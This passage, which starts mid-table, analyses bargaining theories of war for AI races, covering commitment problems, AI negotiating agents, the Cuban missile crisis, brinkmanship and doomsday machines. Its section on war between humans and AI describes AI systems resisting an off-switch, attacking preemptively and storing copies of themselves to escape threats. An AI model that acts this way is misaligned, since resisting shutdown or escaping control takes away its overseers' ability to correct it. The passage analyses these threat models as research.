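| Both lose a further 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 80% | 0 |

All of these results follow from one formula. The chance of war is (s − k)/2s, where s is the spread of B's possible costs and k is A's cost plus B's lowest possible cost. If k is at least as large as s, the chance is zero. A danger that both sides recognise and share raises k, which makes war less likely, but one whose size only one side knows may raise s instead, which can make war more likely.

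A widely accepted estimate of the risk of catastrophe should therefore help two powers in an AI race to settle, but fear that one government keeps to itself may not. For example, if China were privately terrified of a conflict over AI and the United States only suspected it, the United States might be tempted to test how much China would concede.

Once the shared danger is great enough to prevent war, any further danger benefits the side making the demand. With an extra loss of 0.3 for each side, A demands 80% and B accepts. B avoids war but is worse off than when the danger was half as large.

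### Whether any procedure could guarantee peace

In the example, war comes from the way the two sides bargain. A rule that split the territory evenly would have been better than war for both, whatever B's cost. The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay have studied more generally when a procedure that always avoids war can exist, and found that it depends on what the two sides are hiding from each other.

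If the costs of war are the only private information and both sides agree on p, such a procedure always exists. Giving A a share of p and B the rest gives each side what it would win from war on average, without the cost.

Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Suppose each state has a 50% chance of having a secret weapon. A state with the weapon has a 90% chance of beating one without it, and otherwise the odds are even. An armed state doesn't know whether its rival is armed, so it puts its own chance of winning at 70%. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, an armed state expects 0.6 from fighting and will refuse any procedure that gives it less on average.

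If a procedure never led to war, an unarmed state could claim to have the weapon and collect the same 60%. The procedure would then have to give every state at least 60% on average, which is impossible with only 100% to divide. A procedure that never led to war would become possible if war did at least 0.2 of damage to each side, because even an armed state would then expect no more than half from fighting. So a known shared danger can help here too, by making war unattractive even to a state that is secretly strong.

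### When power is shifting

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that private information can explain long wars. After a few years of fighting, the two sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell also points out that in the months before Britain went to war in 1939, it became more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give him.

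Powell argues that many wars happen because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to restrain itself later. The declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon notes that it may do so even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

Suppose a territory yields the same benefit every year, and a war would destroy a fraction d of all future benefits. A's chance of winning is p this year and will be p + Δ from next year onwards. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If B waits, A will want at least what it could then get by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d), so B will have at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). A can offer B everything this year, but that counts for little if both states care about the distant future. B therefore does better by attacking when

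(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

which simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is how much A's no-agreement payoff will rise, and the right side is the surplus from peace. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

If war would destroy a tenth of everything, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in A's chance of winning is enough to make B attack. An AI breakthrough that raised A's chance from 50% to 99% would be enough unless war would destroy about a third of everything or more. If war would destroy half of everything, no shift in power is large enough.

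That is encouraging, but only if the danger comes from war. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50% to 60%, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. B would get 0.4 of the original total by fighting now and 0.52 by waiting, so it waits. Now suppose A's AI programme also has a 25% chance of destroying everything, and war would stop the programme. Waiting would then get B only 0.39 on average, so it prefers to attack. The two sides could still avoid war if A agreed to stop the programme and B could check that it had.

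German leaders risked a great war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Austria-Hungary and Germany would have had no way to hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war on its own, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

A rising state can sometimes reassure its rival by giving up part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. The growth caps in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would serve a similar purpose.

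Advantages from striking first create much the same problem. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting, and the odds are even. Any share for A between 40% and 60% is then better than war for both. But if whichever side attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, each needs at least 55% to have no incentive to attack, so no split can satisfy both. They would both prefer an even split to war at even odds, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

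States can also fight over things that would make the winner stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell discusses a later model by Fearon in which a series of small concessions does not lead to war as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. A concession that changes the balance abruptly, such as giving up a mountain pass, can lead to war.

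Peace can also be expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that if the United States had to pay indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union, the cost might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Suppose deterrence takes 30% of a country's output every year, while a war would destroy 20% but end the need for deterrence, and a defeated country would keep nothing. A country with a 90% chance of winning would expect to keep 72% of its output if it fought and 70% if it stayed at peace. If war would destroy 40%, the country would expect to keep only 54% by fighting, so it would keep paying for deterrence.

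### Things that nobody can divide

The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two princes cannot share a throne, but Fearon points out that they could in principle take turns. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and avoid costly wars. Governments can also trade money or concessions on other issues. When governments can't find a compromise, Fearon thinks the obstacle is more likely to be domestic politics than the nature of the disputed issue.

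Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war over a throne, both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds. But the loser of the draw might reject the result and fight anyway.

### Haggling over a deal that lasts

A long future together should make promises easier to keep, because each side has more to lose by cheating. But it may also delay agreement, as Fearon pointed out in a 1998 article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. The longer a deal will last, the more each side can gain by holding out for better terms.

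Suppose two countries, A and B, can choose between two treaties. One gives A 6 units a year and B 4, and the other gives A 4 and B 6. Neither country gets anything until they agree. If the arrangement would last 11 years, a country that accepts its worse treaty now gets 44 units. If it holds out for a year, it loses 4 units but might secure 2 more in each of the next 10 years. Holding out is worthwhile if the chance that the other side will give way is more than 20%. If the arrangement would last 101 years, a chance above 2% is enough. If both sides reason this way, many years could pass without a treaty.

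A deal dividing the long-term future would last about as long as any deal can. A shared danger makes holding out less attractive if the danger persists until the parties agree. With a 5% risk of catastrophe during the year of delay, a country in the 101-year example would need almost a 13% chance that the other side would give way for holding out to be worthwhile. Temporary agreements, such as those Forethought proposes for space, would also reduce the reward for holding out.

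### Bargaining between AI systems

Governments or companies might one day let AI systems bargain for them. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that such systems could fail to reach a deal even if they were highly intelligent and each did what its developers wanted. One reason it gives is that there are several reasonable ways to choose among the deals that both sides prefer to conflict.

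In the earlier race between powers A and B with a 50% chance of losing everything, the Nash solution gave A 60. Equal shares would give it 50, and both powers would prefer either division to racing. If A's system insists on the Nash solution and B's insists on equal shares, their demands add up to 110 and they fail to agree. A greater danger may not help much. Even with a 90% chance of losing everything, the Nash solution gives A 52, so the two demands still add up to more than 100.

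According to the Center, an intelligent system might reject a deal even knowing that war would follow, because a firm policy of refusing unfair offers protects it from exploitation. A system could acquire such a policy through training or by imitating people, or its developers could build it in. Developers probably wouldn't want a system that accepted any offer, since it would be easy to take advantage of.

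Two systems could also start with different assumptions about each other. One might make a threat it believed was credible, while the other thought it was a bluff. The Center thinks these mismatches are more likely when developers train their systems separately. It compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48%. Across 15 small-scale societies, averages ranged from 25% to 57%. This shows that people learn different ideas of what to offer, but it's only weak evidence about how AI systems would bargain.

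The systems might first try to agree on a common rule, but each rule favours one side, so choosing between them is another bargaining problem. The Center suggests that human developers deal with this in advance, while they are still unsure which rule would benefit them. They could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together.

The argument for acting early makes sense, but it's weaker when one developer is already well ahead and can guess which rule would favour it. A joint system would avoid bargaining between AI systems, but the Center admits it knows of no real case in which parties merged their projects to solve a coordination problem. Parties have usually preferred agreements and common standards.

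### War between humans and AI

Humanity might also go to war with AI systems that have goals of their own. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to systems with roughly human-level power. Vastly stronger systems would lose almost nothing in a war, so they would have little reason to bargain.

Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Nobody has fought such a war before, and there is no obvious way to estimate the chance of victory from a score on an AI test. Many people might also refuse to believe that AI systems could win, or even bargain.

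The balance of power would also keep changing, because AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power. They might also improve suddenly, or speed up their own development. Humans would then have a reason to attack before AI systems became more powerful, and AI systems that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

An off-switch would be especially hard to bargain over, since an AI system that accepted one would be giving up power. Goldstein says the same of self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would cause a limited shift in power. That seems too pessimistic, since by Powell's condition a shift in power need not cause war if it is smaller than the surplus from peace. Goldstein's own proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities could work for the same reason.

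Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect obvious boundaries, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AI systems might have no cities or civilians, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in return.

Goldstein's suggestions include giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica and publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster, so that AI systems would know which cluster they would lose by attacking a given city. This threat would be weak if the systems could store copies of themselves elsewhere. Making war less destructive would save lives if war broke out, but it would also narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

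### What verification by AI could change

AI might help governments check claims they currently have to take on trust. It seems most promising for claims about hidden military strength. An AI inspector could examine both sides' forces, report only their chances of winning, and delete everything else it had learned. Japan could have used such an inspector in 1904 to convince Russia of its strength without revealing its plans. Both governments would first have to trust the inspector, though, and it would have to find weapons they were trying to hide.

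Verifying how much a government fears war would be harder, because leaders can keep that to themselves. If a government handed the decision to an AI system, an inspector might be able to examine the system instead. But Goldstein points out that AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

A government might also have little reason to let anyone inspect it. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, if B proved that its cost of war was 0.05, A would demand 55%, leaving B with what it expected from fighting. If B's cost were 0.3, proving it would raise A's demand from 65% to 80%. Verification would prevent war, but all the gains would go to A. To persuade B to accept inspections, A would have to promise not to take full advantage of what it learned.

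Better inspections would only partly solve commitment problems. An inspector can confirm that a country is keeping its promises today, but the country may still have a reason to break them next year. Frequent checks would help if they caught a violation while it was small, because Powell's condition depends on how far power can shift before the other side responds.

AI could do more as a commitment device, an arrangement that removes a party's freedom to break its word. The tamper-proof controllers that Forethought hopes for would be one example. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that credible commitments can help parties coordinate, because once one side has committed, the other does best by adapting. But the side that commits first can choose the terms it prefers, so both might rush to commit first. If they committed to incompatible terms at the same time, they could make war more likely.

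If the disputed thing can't be divided, an AI system could run a lottery that both sides knew was fair, but the loser would still have to honour the result. Verification would help least where the parties disagree about what is fair. Each could learn exactly what the other would insist on, and their demands might still add up to more than there was to divide.

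## The Cuban missile crisis and the advantage of accepting more risk

In October 1962, the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union both knew that a nuclear war would ruin their countries. Each still raised the risk of war for several days, hoping the other would give way first. They settled in time to avoid war, on terms more even than the American public knew for the next 25 years.

### What each side asked for

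The Soviet Union had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and in mid-October an American spy plane photographed the launch sites. President Kennedy demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles and announced a naval blockade, while his generals prepared to bomb the sites and invade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to protect Cuba's communist government, which the United States had tried to overthrow the year before. He also objected to the American Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, just across the Soviet border.

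In a letter to Kennedy on 26 October, Khrushchev proposed a way to end the crisis (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). If the United States promised not to invade Cuba, the island would no longer need Soviet military specialists. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that would tighten as both men pulled, until neither had the strength to untie it. A second letter the next morning also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

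In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, Kennedy (1962) accepted the terms of the first letter and didn't mention Turkey. The Soviet Union would remove its weapons under United Nations supervision, and the United States would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion.

That evening, the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, made a further offer in person to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published Dobrynin's cable about the meeting. Robert Kennedy told him that the Jupiters could leave Turkey in four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. He asked for an answer by the next day, and Khrushchev accepted in a radio broadcast on 28 October.

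### Dangers outside the leaders' control

Both leaders made threats on purpose, but some of the worst moments of the crisis were accidents. On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace, where the Soviets could have mistaken it for the last reconnaissance flight before an attack. According to HistoryNet, the US defence secretary heard about it 101 minutes after the plane entered Soviet airspace. About 20 minutes later, news came that another U-2 was missing over Cuba. Soviet officers had shot it down with a missile without asking Moscow, killing the pilot.

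The same night, American ships and planes forced a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, came up to find searchlights, gunfire and low-flying planes. He thought war had started, ordered a dive and called for the torpedo. A signalling officer blocking the stairway delayed him. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signalling, and calmed Savitsky down.

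The evidence for this story is weaker than its fame suggests. The fullest version comes from a 2012 interview with the commander of a different submarine. In his only known public talk on the subject, Arkhipov said that a captain in that position could have dived and fired, but he did not mention his own role.

Robert Kennedy appealed to the fear of losing control in his talk with Dobrynin. He said that if American planes began to return fire over Cuba, a chain reaction would be very hard to stop, and that some generals were itching for a fight. Khrushchev later remembered a stronger warning, that the army might overthrow the president. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, denied that there was ever such a danger. Whether or not Robert Kennedy was sincere, talking this way let him threaten war while insisting that his brother didn't want one.

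Some of the danger had no effect on the bargaining because one side didn't know about it. American intelligence never detected the torpedo on B-59 or the nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union kept in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Kennedy was therefore taking a greater risk than he realized.

### A secret concession

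The Jupiters were a good concession because they were worth little to the United States. Khrushchev himself called them obsolete, but the promise to remove them would help him justify a retreat to his colleagues, as Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen explained in 1989. Secrecy also kept Kennedy from appearing to trade away an ally's defences under pressure.

Secrecy also left Khrushchev with nothing in writing. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how he sent a private letter to confirm the swap and Robert Kennedy handed it back. Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would keep its promise, but that a document might surface and ruin his career. Khrushchev could have embarrassed both brothers by revealing the deal, but President Kennedy's advisers had agreed that any Soviet mention of it would void it. So each side had a reason to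 stay quiet and keep its word. The United States removed its missiles from Turkey in the spring of 1963.

The promise not to invade Cuba was also loose. A later American memo, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, describes it as an implicit understanding that was "never formally buttoned down". Both sides had still kept to it when the memo was written. This shows that rivals can sometimes keep an agreement without someone to enforce it, although in this case neither side stood to gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

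Kennedy told three former presidents that he had rejected the trade over Turkey. He also secretly edited a magazine article that quoted Rusk as saying the other side had "just blinked". For decades, many people concluded from the crisis that the firmer side had won. The National Security Archive (2024) complains that political scientists rushed to model the crisis before the evidence was available.

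### Did fear produce the agreements of 1963?

In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. In August, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlaws nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground.

Fear explains the hotline well. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, according to the heading in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), but the White House did not have it until 9:15 p.m. Washington time, roughly 12 hours later. People had suggested a direct line before, but the crisis showed how badly the leaders needed one. The hotline also made both sides safer without requiring either to give up territory or weapons, so they had little to bargain over.

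The treaty is harder to explain. The two leaders turned to disarmament as soon as the crisis ended, in letters quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Kennedy named a test ban and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons as priorities. The timing is also consistent with the crisis having helped bring about the treaty. The Soviet Union rejected a very similar treaty that the United States and Britain proposed in August 1962, before the crisis, but signed this one a year later.

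But other things had changed that year. Both superpowers had completed large series of atmospheric tests and had less need for more. The Soviet Union's quarrel with China had grown worse, and neither superpower wanted China to get the bomb. People had also been worried about radioactive fallout since the 1950s, which gave both governments a reason to sign unrelated to Cuba.

Fear also did not settle the hardest issue, which was underground tests. Banning them would have required inspections, and the Soviet Union offered two or three a year when the United States wanted at least seven. The negotiators reached agreement only by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Even a complete ban would have done little to prevent another crisis like the one over Cuba, so the danger of war added little directly to the surplus from signing. The crisis probably made both leaders more eager for a treaty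 they already had other reasons to want.

The scare also didn't make either side less interested in weapons. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building missiles until it roughly matched the American force. If being the weaker side had hurt it in 1962, this buildup was a sensible response, and a shared catastrophe risk can encourage a buildup just as easily as a treaty.

### Threats that leave something to chance

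A government's threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy the government too. The economist Thomas Schelling found a way around this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued as Schelling 1980). A government that would never choose war outright can still take a step that might lead to war, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance".

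History News Network quotes an illustration in which two people stand at the edge of a cliff, and either will win a large prize as soon as the other gives in. Neither can credibly threaten to jump and drag the other down. But one of them can dance closer and closer to the edge, and will win if the other is less willing to risk a slip. The blockade of Cuba worked similarly. Kennedy only had to convince Khrushchev that the confrontation at sea might lead to nuclear war, not that Kennedy would choose one.

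This kind of brinkmanship depends on a real chance of a war that nobody wants, because the threat is empty if leaders always stay in control. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* discusses how much of nuclear strategy rests on the assumption that this chance exists. The events of 27 October suggest that leaders don't always stay in control, though none of the accidents that day led to war.

The people making the decisions are also a source of chance. Reid Pauly and McDermott, who study the psychology of brinkmanship, point to differences in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. Savitsky and Arkhipov saw the same lights from the same tower, but only one of them thought he was under attack.

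### The game of Chicken

Strategists often compare brinkmanship to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose 100 units are at stake. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 20 and the other gets 80. If both swerve, each gets 50, and if neither does, they crash and get nothing.

A driver who expects the other to swerve should keep going. A driver who expects the other to keep going should swerve, since 20 is better than nothing. There are therefore two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and each driver prefers a different one. Like the AI bargainers described earlier, both therefore have a reason to commit first, for example by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. (A machine that retaliates automatically would have the same purpose.)

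In another equilibrium, both drivers act at random. Let q be the chance that the other driver keeps going. A driver who keeps going gets 80(1 − q) on average, and one who swerves gets 50(1 − q) + 20q. The two are equal when q is 60%, so the chance of a crash is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and each driver gets 32 on average.

If each driver instead loses 100 in a crash, the same calculation gives a q of 20%. Making the crash worse lowers its chance to 4% and leaves both drivers better off, with an average of 44 each.

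If driver B would lose 100 in a crash and driver A would lose nothing, B still keeps going 60% of the time and A only 20%, so the driver with more to lose wins more often. This happens because each driver's chance of keeping going must leave the other indifferent between keeping going and swerving. Few people would expect real drivers to behave this way, but the example shows that having less to lose isn't an advantage in every model.

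### Calculating how much risk to accept

A simpler approach is to ask how much risk one side should accept before it gives in. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen worked out an answer for wage disputes. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, applied the same idea to threats.

Suppose a party demands 80 and its rival offers 40. If talks break down, the party gets 20. Holding out with a chance r of breakdown is worth 80(1 − r) + 20r on average, while accepting is worth 40. Holding out is better as long as r is below 67%. The general formula for this critical risk is

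critical risk = (own demand − rival's offer) / (own demand − no-agreement payoff)

If a new danger lowers the no-agreement payoff from 20 to 0, the critical risk falls from 40/60 to 40/80, or 50%. The party becomes more cautious even though its goals have not changed.

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and each demands 60 and offers the other 40. Without an agreement, party A would initially get 20 and party B would get 0. The table shows what happens as a common danger lowers both no-agreement payoffs by the same amount.

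| Loss from the common danger, each party | No-agreement payoffs (A/B) | A's critical risk | B's critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20/0 | 50% | 33% |
| 20 | 0/−20 | 33% | 25% |
| 100 | −80/−100 | 14% | 12.5% |

Both parties become more cautious as the danger grows, but A can always accept more risk than B. Zeuthen assumed that the party with the lower critical risk would make the next concession, so B concedes in every row. The economist John Harsanyi later showed that concessions of this kind lead to the Nash solution, because the party with the lower critical risk is always the one whose proposal gives the smaller product of the two parties' gains. The Nash solution is 60/40 in all three rows, as in the earlier examples where both powers lost the same amount.

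The party with less to lose therefore keeps its advantage, whether its position comes from strength, better shelters or indifference to disaster. A trailing AI developer that cuts back on safety would be exploiting a similar advantage. In practice, the advantage could be less reliable when the danger is very great. In the last row, the two critical risks differ by less than two percentage points, and no government could estimate its rival's critical risk that precisely. Ellsberg (1968) made a related point in his lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, concluding that successful blackmail is an art because payoffs and risks are matters of judgement.

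The formula also shows why the offer on Turkey could have mattered so much. A better offer lowers the critical risk of the party receiving it, as a greater danger does. If a party demands 80 and would get 0 without an agreement, raising its rival's offer from 40 to 60 cuts its critical risk from 50% to 25%. If the offer stayed at 40, the party's no-agreement payoff would have to fall to −80 to have the same effect. Giving up some obsolete missiles was therefore a much safer way for Kennedy to make Khrushchev cautious than making a breakdown more terrible.

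### When neither side knows the other's resolve

Critical risk is easy to calculate only when a party knows how likely its rival is to hold out. Powell studied crises in which parties lack this knowledge. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 2014, first published in 1987) models a crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves between two states that could destroy each other. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 2013, first published in 1988) analyzes what happens when neither state knows the other's resolve.

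A one-round example, much simpler than Powell's models, shows the problem. Two states each choose whether to stand firm or yield over a prize of 100. If only one stands firm, it takes everything. If both yield, they split the prize. If both stand firm, there is a 20% chance of disaster, and otherwise they split the prize. Each state would lose either 250 or 600 in a disaster, with equal probability, and only that state knows which.

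A state that would lose 250 in a disaster stands firm, because that gets it 45 on average and yielding gets it 25. If it would lose 600, standing firm gets it only 10 on average, so it yields. When both states would lose only 250, they both stand firm and run a 20% risk of disaster, which gives each an average payoff of −10. Either would have yielded if it had known that the other would also stand firm.

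A shared danger may not prevent this. If disaster became worse for both states by 100, or even by 190, tougher states would still stand firm because each would hope its rival was weaker. They would run the same risk of disaster as before, but with more to lose.

More knowledge can also make a crisis more dangerous. Two states that would each lose 600 both yield, partly because each fears that the other is tougher. If they discovered that they were equally frightened, each might be tempted to stand firm. Powell likewise found in a 1988 article that reducing misperception can destabilise a crisis. He also found that the more resolute state doesn't always prevail, and that a state can even become less likely to prevail as its resolve increases. Those results are a serious problem for the view that a willingness to run risks reliably helps a state prevail.

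Early models of brinkmanship mostly ignored ordinary military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off between power and risk, in which using more force may improve a state's chances on the battlefield but also make nuclear escalation more likely. In this model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. In a more recent model, from *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, the risk of accidental escalation can lead states to spend either more or less on conventional forces, so recognising a shared danger doesn't always lead them to disarm.

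### What the record of nuclear crises shows

If having less to lose is an advantage, a country with a larger nuclear arsenal should do better in a crisis, because it can expect to suffer less in a nuclear war. Kroenig (2013) tested this in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* using 52 pairs of opposing states in nuclear crises, and found that the states with superior arsenals were more likely to win. A later version, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, found that these states were more than ten times as likely as their rivals to achieve their basic goals.

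Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state tried to compel another to do something by threatening military force. States with nuclear weapons were no more successful than states without them, though Sechser and Fuhrmann think the weapons may still help to deter attacks.

Both findings could be right, because Kroenig compared larger and smaller arsenals in crises between nuclear states, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that didn't. A larger arsenal might help against another nuclear power, even if nuclear weapons rarely help a state coerce a country without them.

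But Kroenig's result may not hold up. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, reanalysed his data and found that the link between superiority and victory depended heavily on the coding of the variables and the choice of statistical model. Their own results instead linked victory to whether a state's weapons could survive an attack and strike back.

The Cuban crisis shows how much the coding can matter. The United States, which had many more nuclear weapons, got the missiles out of Cuba. The Soviet Union got the Jupiters out of Turkey and a promise not to invade Cuba, which was what Khrushchev had said he wanted. Coding the crisis as a clear win for the stronger side would leave out these Soviet gains. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley uses the same crisis to question how researchers decide which state was the challenger. The Soviet Union challenged the status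 quo by sending the missiles, but the United States then made the threat.

Another difficulty is that states choose which crises to enter. If weak opponents usually gave in before a nuclear power had to threaten them, the threats on record would mostly involve stubborn opponents, and nuclear weapons would seem less useful than they are. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their result survives tests for this, but *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) argues that most studies on both sides of the dispute handle this problem badly.

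*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that the results also conflict because crises work in different ways. In some, a leader might use nuclear weapons deliberately, and in others the main danger is losing control. An average over all of them may not describe either kind well. With only 52 pairs of states, and few crises as dangerous as Cuba, we can't estimate with any confidence how much accepting more risk helps a state.

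### Does it help to seem mad?

A leader who has at least as much to lose as a rival might try to seem not to care. Ellsberg listed four ways a government can make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the government itself. It can bind itself to carry out the threat, put up something it will forfeit by backing down, leave its victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

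The last of these became known as the madman theory. President Nixon reportedly used the term to explain how he hoped to force North Vietnam to surrender (Fortune, 2026), but North Vietnam never did. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (MIT Center for International Studies) explains the logic with a version of Chicken in which a drunk drives the smaller car. The drunk would come off worse in a crash but doesn't realise it, so the sober driver has to swerve.

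In *Crazy like a Fox*, McManus carried out the first large statistical test of the theory, using news reports to measure which leaders had reputations for madness. Such a reputation made a leader worse at deterring challenges in general. Improbable Research's *The Madman Theory* (2020) reports that in crises it was sometimes harmful but could help under certain conditions. Cause and effect are hard to separate in these data, since journalists may be quicker to call leaders mad when they are already in constant conflict.

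McManus explains the harm as a commitment problem. Leaders who seem mad can make their threats more believable, but their promises of peace become less believable, especially when their reputation for madness is very strong.

The critical-risk formula shows how this can backfire. Suppose a state holds something worth 80, and a rival threatens war unless it gives up half. War would leave the state with nothing. If it trusts the rival to stop there, giving in is worth 40 and the state's critical risk is 50%. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival will come back for the rest, giving in is worth only 20 and its critical risk rises to 75%. The rival's apparent madness may make war seem more likely, but it also makes the state more willing to risk it.

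Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in return for a promise that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, which Kennedy refused to put in writing. Khrushchev would have had much less reason to accept that deal if he had thought Kennedy was mad.

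## Doomsday machines and automatic retaliation

In February 1950, soon after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, four scientists discussed it on American radio. One of them, the physicist Leo Szilard, explained how a country could build bombs that would kill everyone on Earth, and why it might want them even if it never meant to set them off.

*The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*, by Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950), is the transcript of the broadcast. A hydrogen bomb releases huge numbers of neutrons, and many elements become radioactive when they absorb them. Szilard imagined adding an element that would stay radioactive for about five years, long enough for the radioactive dust to spread around the world and settle. He calculated that 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be more than enough to kill everyone.

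Szilard didn't name the element, but cobalt fits his description. By October, The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) was discussing a "Hydrogen-Cobalt bomb" and another physicist's disagreement with Szilard. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported other physicists' objections that nobody knew exactly how much radiation would kill a person, or how hydrogen bombs would work.

Szilard argued that a country losing a war could stop the winner by threatening to detonate its bombs and kill everyone. This argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. The country could set the bombs off at home, so it wouldn't need a way to deliver them. Harrison Brown, the chemist chairing the discussion, asked whether any nation would really do this rather than accept defeat. Szilard said he didn't know, but that either superpower might threaten it, and he doubted anyone would risk ignoring the threat.

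### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, gave the best-known description of a doomsday machine in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn 2014), he supposes that the United States could spend $10 billion on a device that could destroy all human life. The device would be buried deep underground and connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would trigger the device.

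According to the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn helped found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does very well on the first three. Kahn thought that, apart from problems such as coding errors, it would seem ideal for deterring a direct attack.

A doomsday machine cannot be adequately controlled. If deterrence failed for any reason, the machine would kill everyone and nobody could stop it. Kahn thought that giving leaders the trigger would not solve the problem, because he doubted that any Western country would pay billions to give a few people that much power. He expected most leaders to accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions amounting to surrender, rather than build the machine. He had once worried that a colonel would hear about the machine and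 ask for one, but everyone he spoke to rejected the idea.

Kahn also described a milder "Homicide Pact Machine", which would guarantee only that each side destroyed the other. Policymakers objected to it less, partly because the enemy's weapons, not their own, would kill them. Kahn considered the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system closer to the Homicide Pact Machine. Its leaders feared "decapitation", an American strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), the journalist David Hoffman links this fear to the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put new missiles in Europe. But Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* cites a document that dates Perimeter's approval to 1974, so those missiles can't have been the original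 reason for it.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described Perimeter to the American public after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. On 13 November 1984, a Soviet communications rocket relayed a launch order to a second missile, which launched 40 minutes after the first. American intelligence tracked both launches, but they looked like an ordinary test.

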